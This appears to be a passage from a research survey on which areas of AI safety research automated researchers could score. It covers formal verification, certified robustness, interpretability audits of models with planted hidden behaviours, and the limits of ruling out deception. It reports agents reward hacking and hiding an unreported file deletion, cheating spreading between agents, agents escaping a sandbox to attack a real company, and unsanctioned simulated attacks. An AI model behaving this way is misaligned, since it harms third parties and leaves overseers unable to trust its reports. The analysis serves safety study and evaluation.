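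AI has also written proofs on this scale about ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Programmers had previously fuzzed these libraries, feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, software converted the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines. OpenNET reports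 about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or more than 30 lines per instruction.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. Attempting a proof has a further advantage over getting clean test results, because a case where the proof gets stuck may be a real failure, so the agent learns where to look.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover only 239 specified ways of calling the libraries, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. In those cases, the programs exit normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. A program can meet these conditions and still return a wrong answer.

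Agents can't yet verify everything they are asked to write. *Vero* (2026) asked them for both code and proofs in 43 projects, each with several connected modules. As of August 2026, the best combination of model and software had completed 27, and ten were not completed by any. Given the proofs that followed in the autumn, 27 may already be too low.

### Certifying a worst case by sampling

Sampling can also support a claim about every input in a set, if a known structure links the worst case to an average. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed how to do this for image classifiers in 2019, using a technique called randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and answers with the most common label.

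Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same for every altered picture within a distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The runner-up can't have a probability above $1-p_A$, so a simpler and safe version is $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, and the radius is about 1.16.

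The reason is that an attacker who moves the picture also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the share of copies with the original label can't fall far. After a move of distance $d$, it is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

whatever the classifier. In the example, a move of 0.5 leaves it at 91% or more, and only at a distance of 1.16 could it drop to 50%, where another label might catch up.

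Nobody knows $p_A$ exactly, but if 300 noisy copies all get the same label, the rule of three puts it above 99% with 95% confidence. Those 300 samples therefore certify, with the same confidence, all the infinitely many pictures within 1.16 of the original. Up to 1% of noise patterns may still fool the classifier, but an attacker can't choose among them, because the defender draws the noise after the attacker has chosen the picture.

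The certified distance is small in practice. A standard picture has about 150,000 colour values, so a change of size 1.16 spread evenly over them alters each by about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one of the usual 255 brightness steps. Using more copies increases the distance only a little. If 100,000 copies all agree, the certified distance at 99.9% confidence is about 1.9, and a million copies would raise it to only 2.2. More noise would also increase it, but noise makes pictures harder to classify. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct label within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of the pictures.

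An automated researcher could optimize a certified radius much as it optimizes accuracy. For language models, the difficulty is choosing how to measure the distance between inputs. Some versions of smoothing delete or replace random words, but a user can rephrase a harmful request by changing every word, and adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

### Programs that correct themselves

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld worked out the cleanest theoretical case around 1990. Suppose a program should compute a function $f$ with the property that

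$$f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y),$$

but gives wrong answers on a small share of inputs. To find $f(x)$, a user picks a random number $r$, runs the program on $x+r$ and on $r$, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each of these inputs, taken alone, is completely random, so each run is no more likely to fail than a run on a random test. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error extremely unlikely, even for an input on which the program always fails.

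For example, suppose the program multiplies by 7 modulo 101 and is wrong only for the input 13. A test on one random input has about a 1% chance of hitting 13. With the correction, the user enters 13 only by chance, when $r$ is 13 or 0. One attempt therefore fails about 2% of the time, and a majority of eleven attempts is wrong less than once in 30 million. The user can also test whether the program is good enough to correct by choosing random pairs and checking that the answers add up as they should. A few hundred such checks are plenty.

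This defeats a hidden trigger without finding it, because the program never receives the triggering input directly. In 2024, Goldwasser and three colleagues used the same idea against backdoors that no efficient test can find. Their defence works when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody knows a comparable pattern for a chatbot's answers. A user's question can't be answered by subtracting the answer to one random question from the answer to another.

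### Proofs about neural networks

Another approach is to prove a property of the network itself. Many networks are built from units that output their input if it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). For any given combination of on and off units, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 units allow up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations.

Verifiers avoid most of these by working with ranges. They start from the range of allowed inputs, calculate the range of values each unit can produce, and check whether the final range is acceptable. The calculated ranges can be much too wide. If a network computes the same quantity twice and subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always zero, but a verifier that tracks only each copy's range, 0 to 1, gives the result a range of −1 to 1. The verifier can split the inputs into smaller regions and repeat the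 calculation for each, which narrows the ranges but multiplies the computation.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. They also verified properties of real networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 units and five inputs. One property was that the network never advises a pilot to carry on when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Verification was possible despite the $10^{90}$ combinations of active and inactive units because most of them never arise or don't matter.

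Later tools handle image networks with millions of parameters. Recent verification contests have included one with about 138 million, though only for tiny changes to a picture. The largest language models have thousands of times as many, and no comparable proof about one of them appears to exist. The property to be proved is also harder to define for a language model. An image verifier proves that a picture's label stays the same when the picture changes slightly, whereas a proof that a language model never helps to build a weapon would need a formal description of which texts count as help.

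Developers can make verification easier by training for it. In work published in 2019, Kai Xiao and colleagues trained networks to have fewer connections and more units that stay on, or stay off, throughout the allowed range of inputs. Fewer connections made some previously infeasible verification problems solvable, and the steadier units then made verification 4 to 13 times faster. Such training can greatly reduce accuracy. By 2024, the best networks trained for certification could provably resist a common level of tampering on only about 35% of the pictures in a standard set of small pictures, while ordinary networks label over 95% of the untouched pictures correctly.

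### Is verification hopeless in principle?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that verifying the safety of capable AI systems is mathematically infeasible. As systems become more powerful, society tolerates fewer errors, and Yao claims that checking such low error rates takes exponential time. Parts of the argument are right, but the theorems prove much less than the paper concludes.

The main result translates a known hard problem into a question about AI safety. Given a logical formula with $m$ variables, each true or false, one can build an AI system that takes values for those variables as input and behaves safely exactly when they make the formula true. The system is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for all $2^m$ inputs. Deciding whether it is true for all of them is coNP-complete. An input that makes the formula false is quick to check once found, but nobody knows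 a fast method for proving that no such input exists.

This reasoning works only for error tolerances below $2^{-m}$, because a single bad input among $2^m$ already produces an error rate of $2^{-m}$. Yao says that the result covers practical tolerances such as one in a billion, but the proof applies at that tolerance only if the system has fewer than a billion possible inputs, and a tester could then try them all. For a system with 1,000 input bits, the proof covers only tolerances below about $10^{-301}$. The theorem is an obstacle to proving that a failure is absent from an arbitrary system, but it doesn't rule out using ordinary testing to support an error limit of one in a million.

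Another theorem states that safe neural networks have "measure zero", meaning that randomly chosen weights would have no chance of producing one. The proof fails because, by the paper's own reasoning, the safety margin changes continuously with the weights. A network whose margin is comfortably above the requirement therefore stays safe when its weights change slightly, so the safe networks around it take up a positive volume. In the paper's experiment, about 186 of 50,000 random linear systems (0.372%) met the safety threshold. The paper also argues, by counting, that safe functions are a tiny share of all possible functions, but so are functions that can recognise a cat, and training finds those easily.

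Yao's claim about exponential time needs some assumption beyond coNP-completeness, because a coNP-complete problem can still have an algorithm that is faster than exponential. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, takes time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic published its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Yao never mentions the hypothesis, and coNP-completeness doesn't depend on it.

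It relies on a cryptographic assumption. Yao describes a system that misbehaves whenever a pseudorandom function outputs a 1. Nobody can predict the function's output without its key, and Yao argues that finding an input that triggers the misbehavior takes exponential effort. But the function outputs a 1 on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss the problem only about once in 1,000 tries. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature-based backdoors are a sounder example of failures that no efficient tester can find, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't break those either.

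In any case, the new algorithm offers verifiers little practical help. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, its exponent grows like

$$\frac{n\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}.$$

For a formula with a million variables, this is still about 970,000, taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constant factors. The post adds that the result gives nothing new for many other hard problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. It warns that results derived from the hypothesis have lost their support but haven't become false.

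A better objection to Yao's conclusion is that hardness theorems concern the worst system anyone could build, while developers choose which systems they build. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it crashes, yet Claude proved that hundreds of real programs don't, within stated limits. Yao replies to a related objection that capable AI systems will seek out edge cases, so every deployment becomes a worst case. That is a reason to demand guarantees for every input, but it doesn't show that a network trained to be verifiable is hard to verify. Yao does list restricting a system's expressive power as one way forward, but certified image networks lose accuracy, which suggests that the restriction could greatly reduce capability. Current frontier models were not designed for verification, and nobody knows how much capability they would lose if they were.

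### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed building AI systems around proofs. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, for instance that the chance of a certain harm stays below one in a million. The proof need not cover the AI's internal workings. For example, an AI could propose a control program for a power grid together with a proof that the program keeps every line within its load limit, and the operators would run it only if the proof passed a check.

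For an automated researcher, this would replace a sample of tests with a check that covers every case in the model. The hard part would then be writing the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck shifts to deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells verification, but the example of the database that stopped storing data supports their claim. If the specification omits a requirement, an agent that optimises something else has no reason to meet it, and the proof will still be valid.

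Translating prose into a formal statement is difficult even in mathematics, where prose is unusually precise. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's announced result on the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. The paper also proved that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose in general is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. That result, too, is about the general case. People can agree on what one important sentence means if enough experts examine it for long enough, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis.

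The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that there is no agreed mathematical definition of "do not deceive". If deception means asserting something the system believes to be false, a verifier would need a mathematical definition of what a neural network believes. This definition would also forbid writing a villain's lies in a play and permit misleading a user with carefully chosen true statements. A definition based on effects, such as leaving the user with false beliefs, needs a model of the user's mind and would count honest mistakes as deception. An agent searching for a model that provably meets either definition might find one that deceives people in a way the definition doesn't cover.

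Proponents reply that safety requires much less than a formal account of human values. It may be enough to specify a few catastrophic outcomes, to err on the side of forbidding too much, and to have AI help people write and criticise the specifications. In some cases, a proof also removes the need to establish that the AI is honest. If the grid operators check the proof and trust the world model, it doesn't matter whether the AI that wrote the control program was trying to deceive them.

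This is a good answer for a power grid, where engineers know the load limits and can describe the physics. It is much weaker for an assistant that advises people in ordinary language. Whether its advice does harm depends on what readers believe and do next, and nobody has a world model of that which a proof could rely on.

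## Which parts of safety research escape the difficulty?

Nobody can yet prove that an assistant's advice never does harm, but many kinds of bad advice don't call for such a proof, because they are common enough to count or mild enough to fix afterwards. Three questions help to sort safety research by how well an automated search for better methods could work:

- Is the goal a failure rate that current tests can measure?
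- Can people correct a failure after it occurs?
- Can a researcher show success with a witness, such as an input that triggers a failure, or with a certificate, such as a formal proof?

An area of safety research escapes the difficulty if researchers can measure the failure rate they are aiming for, or can use a witness or certificate to verify whether they have succeeded. Either gives an automated researcher a score that reflects the goal. Whether failures can be corrected also matters, because it determines how low the failure rate has to be.

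Most failures of today's agents seem correctable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which an AI model sorted by severity. About 79% describe no real damage or a loss that the user could recover, while 3.4% (121 reports) describe irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified these reports, and we can't calculate a failure rate from them without a count of the uses that went well.

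The table sorts areas by the claims researchers want to make. Several areas involve both an easy claim and a hard one, so they escape the difficulty only partly.

| Area | Measurable rate? | Correctable failures? | Witness or certificate? | Escapes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing sycophancy, hallucination and bias | Yes | Usually | Not needed | Mostly |
| Weak-to-strong supervision, as scored today | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
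| Finding failures | Not needed | Yes, a false report wastes only time | Witness | Yes |
| Verified software | Not needed | Depends on the program | Certificate | Yes, for what the specification covers |
| Misuse filters | For false alarms, but not for the best attackers | Depends on the misuse | Witness that a filter fails | Partly |
| Robustness to hostile inputs | For known attacks | Depends on the use | Certificate for small changes to images | Partly |
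| Interpretability | For explanation scores, but not for hidden goals | Depends on what people decide from it | Witness that a mechanism exists | Partly |
| Auditing models with planted flaws | For planted flaws | Yes, in the laboratory | Witness, since the flaw is known | Partly |
| Ruling out rare deliberate deception in models more capable than their overseers | No | Perhaps not | Neither | Not at present |

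### Common failures with known answers

Researchers can count failures such as sycophancy, hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and bias. They can ask questions with known answers, assert something wrong and see whether the model agrees, or send pairs of requests that differ only in a person's gender. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests, gives Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen a sycophancy rate of 17.0%. To show that a new training method had halved this rate, a researcher would need about 240 independent conversations per model. If the harm adds up over millions of users, the total is the number of users times an average, which tests measure well.

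The acceptable rate of invented answers still depends on how they are used. An invented reference in a student's essay is a nuisance, but an invented drug dose could kill a patient. A hospital would need a much lower rate, or a pharmacist who checks every dose before a nurse gives it.

Weak-to-strong supervision escapes the difficulty because the experimenters know the right answers. They can calculate a method's accuracy on held-out items, and in Wen and colleagues' experiments a failed training run took less than two hours. But the eventual purpose is to supervise AI systems on questions that nobody can answer yet. A method that works well where an answer key exists might work badly on those questions, and its score wouldn't reveal this. Wen and colleagues think that a general solution would open up research problems that have no score, but people would need some evidence from such problems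 to know that a solution was general.

### Cheating as a measurable rate

Today's agents cheat often enough for tests to measure it, even though cheating sounds like the kind of deliberate misbehaviour that tests would miss. This is usually called reward hacking, which means passing a task's checks while violating its intent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes how Gray Swan measures it by giving each agent 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

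Averaged over the scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Telling 0.8% from 8.0% takes about 120 independent runs per model, by the formula for comparing two rates. Twenty-five scenarios with five repeats each give at least 125 runs, although repeats of the same scenario are not fully independent. An automated researcher could therefore use a test like this to make Gemini 3.8 Flash more honest.

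It would be of little use for improving GPT-6.2 Astra. An agent scores 0.8% if it cheats in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. Telling that rate from GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% would take about 16,000 runs per model, and 125 runs without any cheating would only put the rate below 2.4%. Even Claude Opus 5.5's higher rate of 4.1% has a wide interval, from 1.2% to 7.8%. As agents improve, cheating could become too rare for tests to measure unless the tests get larger.

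The rate of cheating also depends on the situation. In Kouremetis (2026), *Every Model Cheats*, 22 models attempted 23 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark, and 37.1% of their successes involved cheating. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of one set of logs and 3.4% of a set of successful runs. The denominators differ somewhat, but that can hardly explain a tenfold gap. Instructions against cheating reduced the share of attempts with cheating from 33.0% to as little as 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under some of these instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure.

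Agents are also more likely to cheat after seeing another agent cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Teams of automated researchers often share records of their attempts, so an agent that rarely cheats alone may cheat more often in a team.

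A cheating agent can also do damage that people can't undo. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Counting such behaviour in simulations is easier than establishing that it will never happen on a real network.

### Success that anyone can check

Searching for failures escapes the difficulty because one reproducible example is enough to show that a model can fail, however rare the failure. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether it would attack targets outside the limits of a cybersecurity exercise. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), another AI model simulated the whole exercise, so no real system was harmed. The testers switched off the filters that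 normally block such activity. GPT-6 Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned attacks, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

This partly answers Griffin's worry that the most direct safety tests are too dangerous to run. The model may have recognised the simulation and treated the attacks as harmless, but AI systems had already attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests earlier in the year, so the simulated behaviour has precedents.

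Researchers can sometimes make a witness even easier to recognise. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds opportunities to cheat to a set of programming tasks, and a program can detect when an agent takes one. This removes the need for a human or AI judge, whose errors would otherwise hide low rates of cheating. The automatic check covers only the built-in opportunities, so it may miss an agent that cheats in another way.

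Verified software escapes because a proof checker gives the score, though only for failures that the specification covers.

### Filters and hostile inputs

A misuse filter blocks requests for help with crimes or weapons. Developers can measure its average rate of false alarms on harmless requests, and a wrongly blocked user can ask again. Misses are harder to deal with, because the people it is most important to stop are trying to get past the filter.

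Gray Swan reports that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons has a 2.9% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and a 6.2% chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting past Astra's safeguards within 24 attempts.

Attempts to break a model's safeguards aren't independent, as the company's public red-teaming contests show. In figures covering 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up quickly, but differences in skill probably explain much of the result.

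An automated researcher that minimises the average break rate could therefore improve its score by stopping clumsy attackers more often, without slowing down the best ones. It could instead optimise against the strongest known attacks. That would be a better score, and an automated search for new attacks would keep it up to date. But it would still measure resistance only to known methods, and a filter also has to withstand methods invented after its release.

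Whether a safety failure can be corrected depends on what the attacker obtains. A bank can cancel a stolen card number, and a developer can patch the filter that failed to block it, but nobody can take back working instructions for a biological weapon once an attacker has them.

The same split applies to robustness to hostile inputs in general. Agents can readily improve attacks, but researchers can certify defences only in narrow cases, such as against tiny changes to a picture. Even without a certificate, it is worth measuring and improving a defence's success rate against known attacks, especially for systems whose failures people can reverse.

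### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal activity means. One of their common tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each snapshot $x$ of this activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

Each direction $d_j$ represents one feature, and most of the strengths $z_j$ are zero. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single concept, such as legal language.

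Two obvious scores to optimise are explained variance, the share of the variation in the original activity that the sum reproduces, and an explanation score. For the explanation score, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes, a language model writes an explanation of each feature, a prediction task measures how good the explanation is, and the results for individual features combine into an overall figure. Both scores measure typical performance, but someone checking whether a model has a hidden goal needs to know about features that may almost never be active.

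*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an autoencoder with good scores has found the right features. The researchers generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features. The most common were active in about one snapshot in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types of autoencoder reached an explained variance of about 71%, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

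This follows from the experiment's settings, in which a feature contributes to the variation roughly in proportion to how often it is active. The rarest half of the features, 1,600 in all, together account for less than 1% of the variation, so an autoencoder can leave them all out with almost no loss in explained variance. If a real model represents a rare trigger as a feature of this kind, an agent that works to improve explained variance has very little reason to find it.

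Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues instead compared fully trained autoencoders with ones in which some components had to stay at or near random values. The constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of whether researchers could use the features to edit a model's behaviour, the constrained ones scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. An autoencoder can evidently score well even if it has learned little about the model.

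The scoring itself can contain shortcuts. In one common test, an AI judge reads an explanation and a text with some words marked, then decides whether the marked words fit the explanation. Xupeng Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that in a public collection of such tests, the texts where the answer should be "no" had more marks on average (3.6 compared with 1.9). A rule that ignores the explanation and only counts marks reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the AI judges. This rule relied on information about how many marks the "no" texts had, but a version without that information still scored 0.902 on new features, compared with 0.844 for the judges.

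Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score a rule can get without reading the explanation. This advice is even more useful for automated research, because an agent asked to build a better judge could earn a near-perfect score by counting marks. Chen does not show that published rankings of features are wrong.

Positive claims in interpretability are easier to test than negative ones. If researchers think a feature causes a model to flatter its users, they can suppress the feature and see whether the flattery stops. If they claim that a model has no hidden goal, they have to rely on a search that may have missed one.

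### Auditing models with planted flaws

Auditors search a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour without knowing in advance what that behaviour is. Researchers usually practise auditing on models with a flaw they have planted because, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out, they often don't know the truth about naturally occurring misbehaviour.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They also trained the models not to confess these behaviours. An AI agent questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

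The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its audits using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which had another AI model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped less overall but made a difference in particular cases. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts by conversation, and in eight when it could see features from a sparse autoencoder.

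Another tool made the tested model write the user's side of a conversation. The model that favored Anthropic researchers then invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed to find the trigger. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of this model and 14 of 16 on another. This is encouraging evidence about triggers, because the agent didn't have to guess unaided.

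Auditing such models produces a clear score, which agents can raise by trial and error, but it is unclear how well that score predicts success at finding natural flaws. Success depended heavily on how the experimenters had planted the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and then received stronger training against confessing. In that group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

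*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models with planted gender or racial bias in medical settings. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often audits that used only conversation found it, with a correlation of 0.79. A researcher could therefore get a high success rate by planting flaws that the model often states.

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely, because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model. But natural flaws could be easier to detect in some respects, since nobody has trained the model to hide them. The experiments can't show which effect is larger.

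These detection rates allow a rough estimate of how much an audit that finds nothing should lower suspicion. Suppose an auditor never raises false alarms and initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. If audits find 58.0% of such behaviours, an audit that finds nothing lowers that estimate to 30%. If they find only 22.2%, it falls to 44%. The real reduction would be smaller, because auditors do raise false alarms. The benchmark doesn't measure how often, since every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent knows there is something to find.

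### Deception by more capable models

Suppose a model deceives its overseers deliberately but rarely, and is better at deception than they are at detecting it. Tests can't measure how often it deceives, because deceptive acts are scarce, the model may recognise tests, and the people or models that judge its answers may not notice. The model might also prevent people from correcting the failure, for example by hiding the evidence. A single exposed lie would show that the model deceives, but no comparable piece of evidence would show that it is honest. A mathematical proof of honesty would need a formal definition of deception, which nobody has.

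Carlsmith, who is fairly hopeful about automated safety research, accepts that studying behaviour doesn't work on AI systems that successfully manipulate the evidence about themselves. The same systems could sabotage the research or hold back good ideas. Reading a model's internal activity might avoid some of these problems. But to rule out deception this way, researchers would have to show that their tools catch a capable deceiver's rarest lies, and they have no such deceiver to test them on.

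None of this is evidence that current models are secretly plotting. Developers can still achieve many weaker goals, such as reducing common forms of dishonesty, catching clumsy deception and making deception harder to get away with. AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are trying to cause harm, aims to limit what a deceptive model could do rather than prove that it is honest.

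### The dispute over evaluation

Carlsmith divides research into number-raising, ordinary empirical science and conceptual work, and these categories do not match the placements above. Reducing sycophancy is number-raising, while most interpretability and auditing is ordinary empirical science. Deciding which threats to test for and combining the results into a safety case are largely conceptual.

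Carlsmith is hopeful about the empirical part because science has a good record in fields where experiments or mathematics can settle disagreements. Unlike neuroscientists, safety researchers can inspect and alter every part of the system they study, and their experiments run at the speed of computers. Agents could also run experiments on evaluation itself. For example, researchers might insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure whether AI assistance helps those people do better. Or they could exclude recent results in a specialised field from a model's training data and test whether non-specialists can use the model to reproduce them.

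Companies that want to automate capability research or biology also have to judge work that lacks a simple score, so they will pay for better ways to judge it, which could help safety research. Carlsmith cautions that these solutions may arrive too late, and that a mistake in a safety case may leave no chance to try again, while a mistake in capability research usually just wastes a training run.

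The argument's main weakness is that ordinary science is much better at discovering how something works than at establishing that something never happens. The audit experiments are good science by any normal standard and fairly easy for reviewers to evaluate, but they show that an agent with the best available tool misses about two planted flaws in five. To support the optimistic view, Carlsmith would have to show that experts' verdicts on empirical safety research hold up on later models. Researchers could test this by recording how confident experts are in a finding about today's models, then repeating the experiment on the next generation. They would also need cases in which success at finding planted flaws predicted success at finding natural ones.

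Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in safety research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations, which means finding metrics that agents can improve without overfitting. Their experience partly supports this, since they could still understand the agents' methods and spent far less time checking them than inventing them would have taken. But they expect methods to become hard to verify if agents optimise only for results, and suggest training agents to keep their work easy to understand.

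The researchers had less success with evaluation. They built three tasks and worked hard to remove shortcuts. For the programming task, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty so that agents couldn't infer the answer from difficulty alone. The agents still found other shortcuts on two of the three tasks, so only one was usable for the search. All three tasks had answer keys, which should have made them among the easier evaluations to design.

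Critics such as Bowkis and colleagues, and proponents of the automation-collapse argument, reply that choosing the evaluation is the unsolved part, because anyone with a good reason to trust the tests would already have most of a safety method. Both sides agree that this is the difficult part, but they disagree about whether researchers can get better at it with practice, as they can at designing experiments, or whether it is a problem that better scores won't solve.

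Agents might take over some of this work too. Researchers could score an evaluation by how well it separates models with known flaws from sound ones, which would give agents another score to optimize. Someone would still have to choose the flawed models, and the difference between 51.3% and 22.2% in the audits shows how much that choice matters.

To make their case, Wen and colleagues would have to fix an evaluation in advance and let agents optimise against it for a long time. An outside team would then test the winning models for several failures that the evaluation's designers didn't know about. If the models had also improved on each of these failures, or at least not become worse, that would be a reason to trust evaluations of this kind. At least some of the failures should be rare, since common ones would probably have shown up anyway.

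The critics would need stronger evidence than a list of ways evaluations can go wrong, because every science has such a list. They could build models that pass the best evaluations experienced designers can devise but are unsafe in a way the designers accept as serious. They would then have to repeat the exercise after the designers had studied their mistakes. If unsafe models kept passing at the same rate, that would be strong evidence against treating evaluation design as an ordinary bottleneck. If fewer passed each time, the critics would have to explain why further work would not fix the remaining failures.
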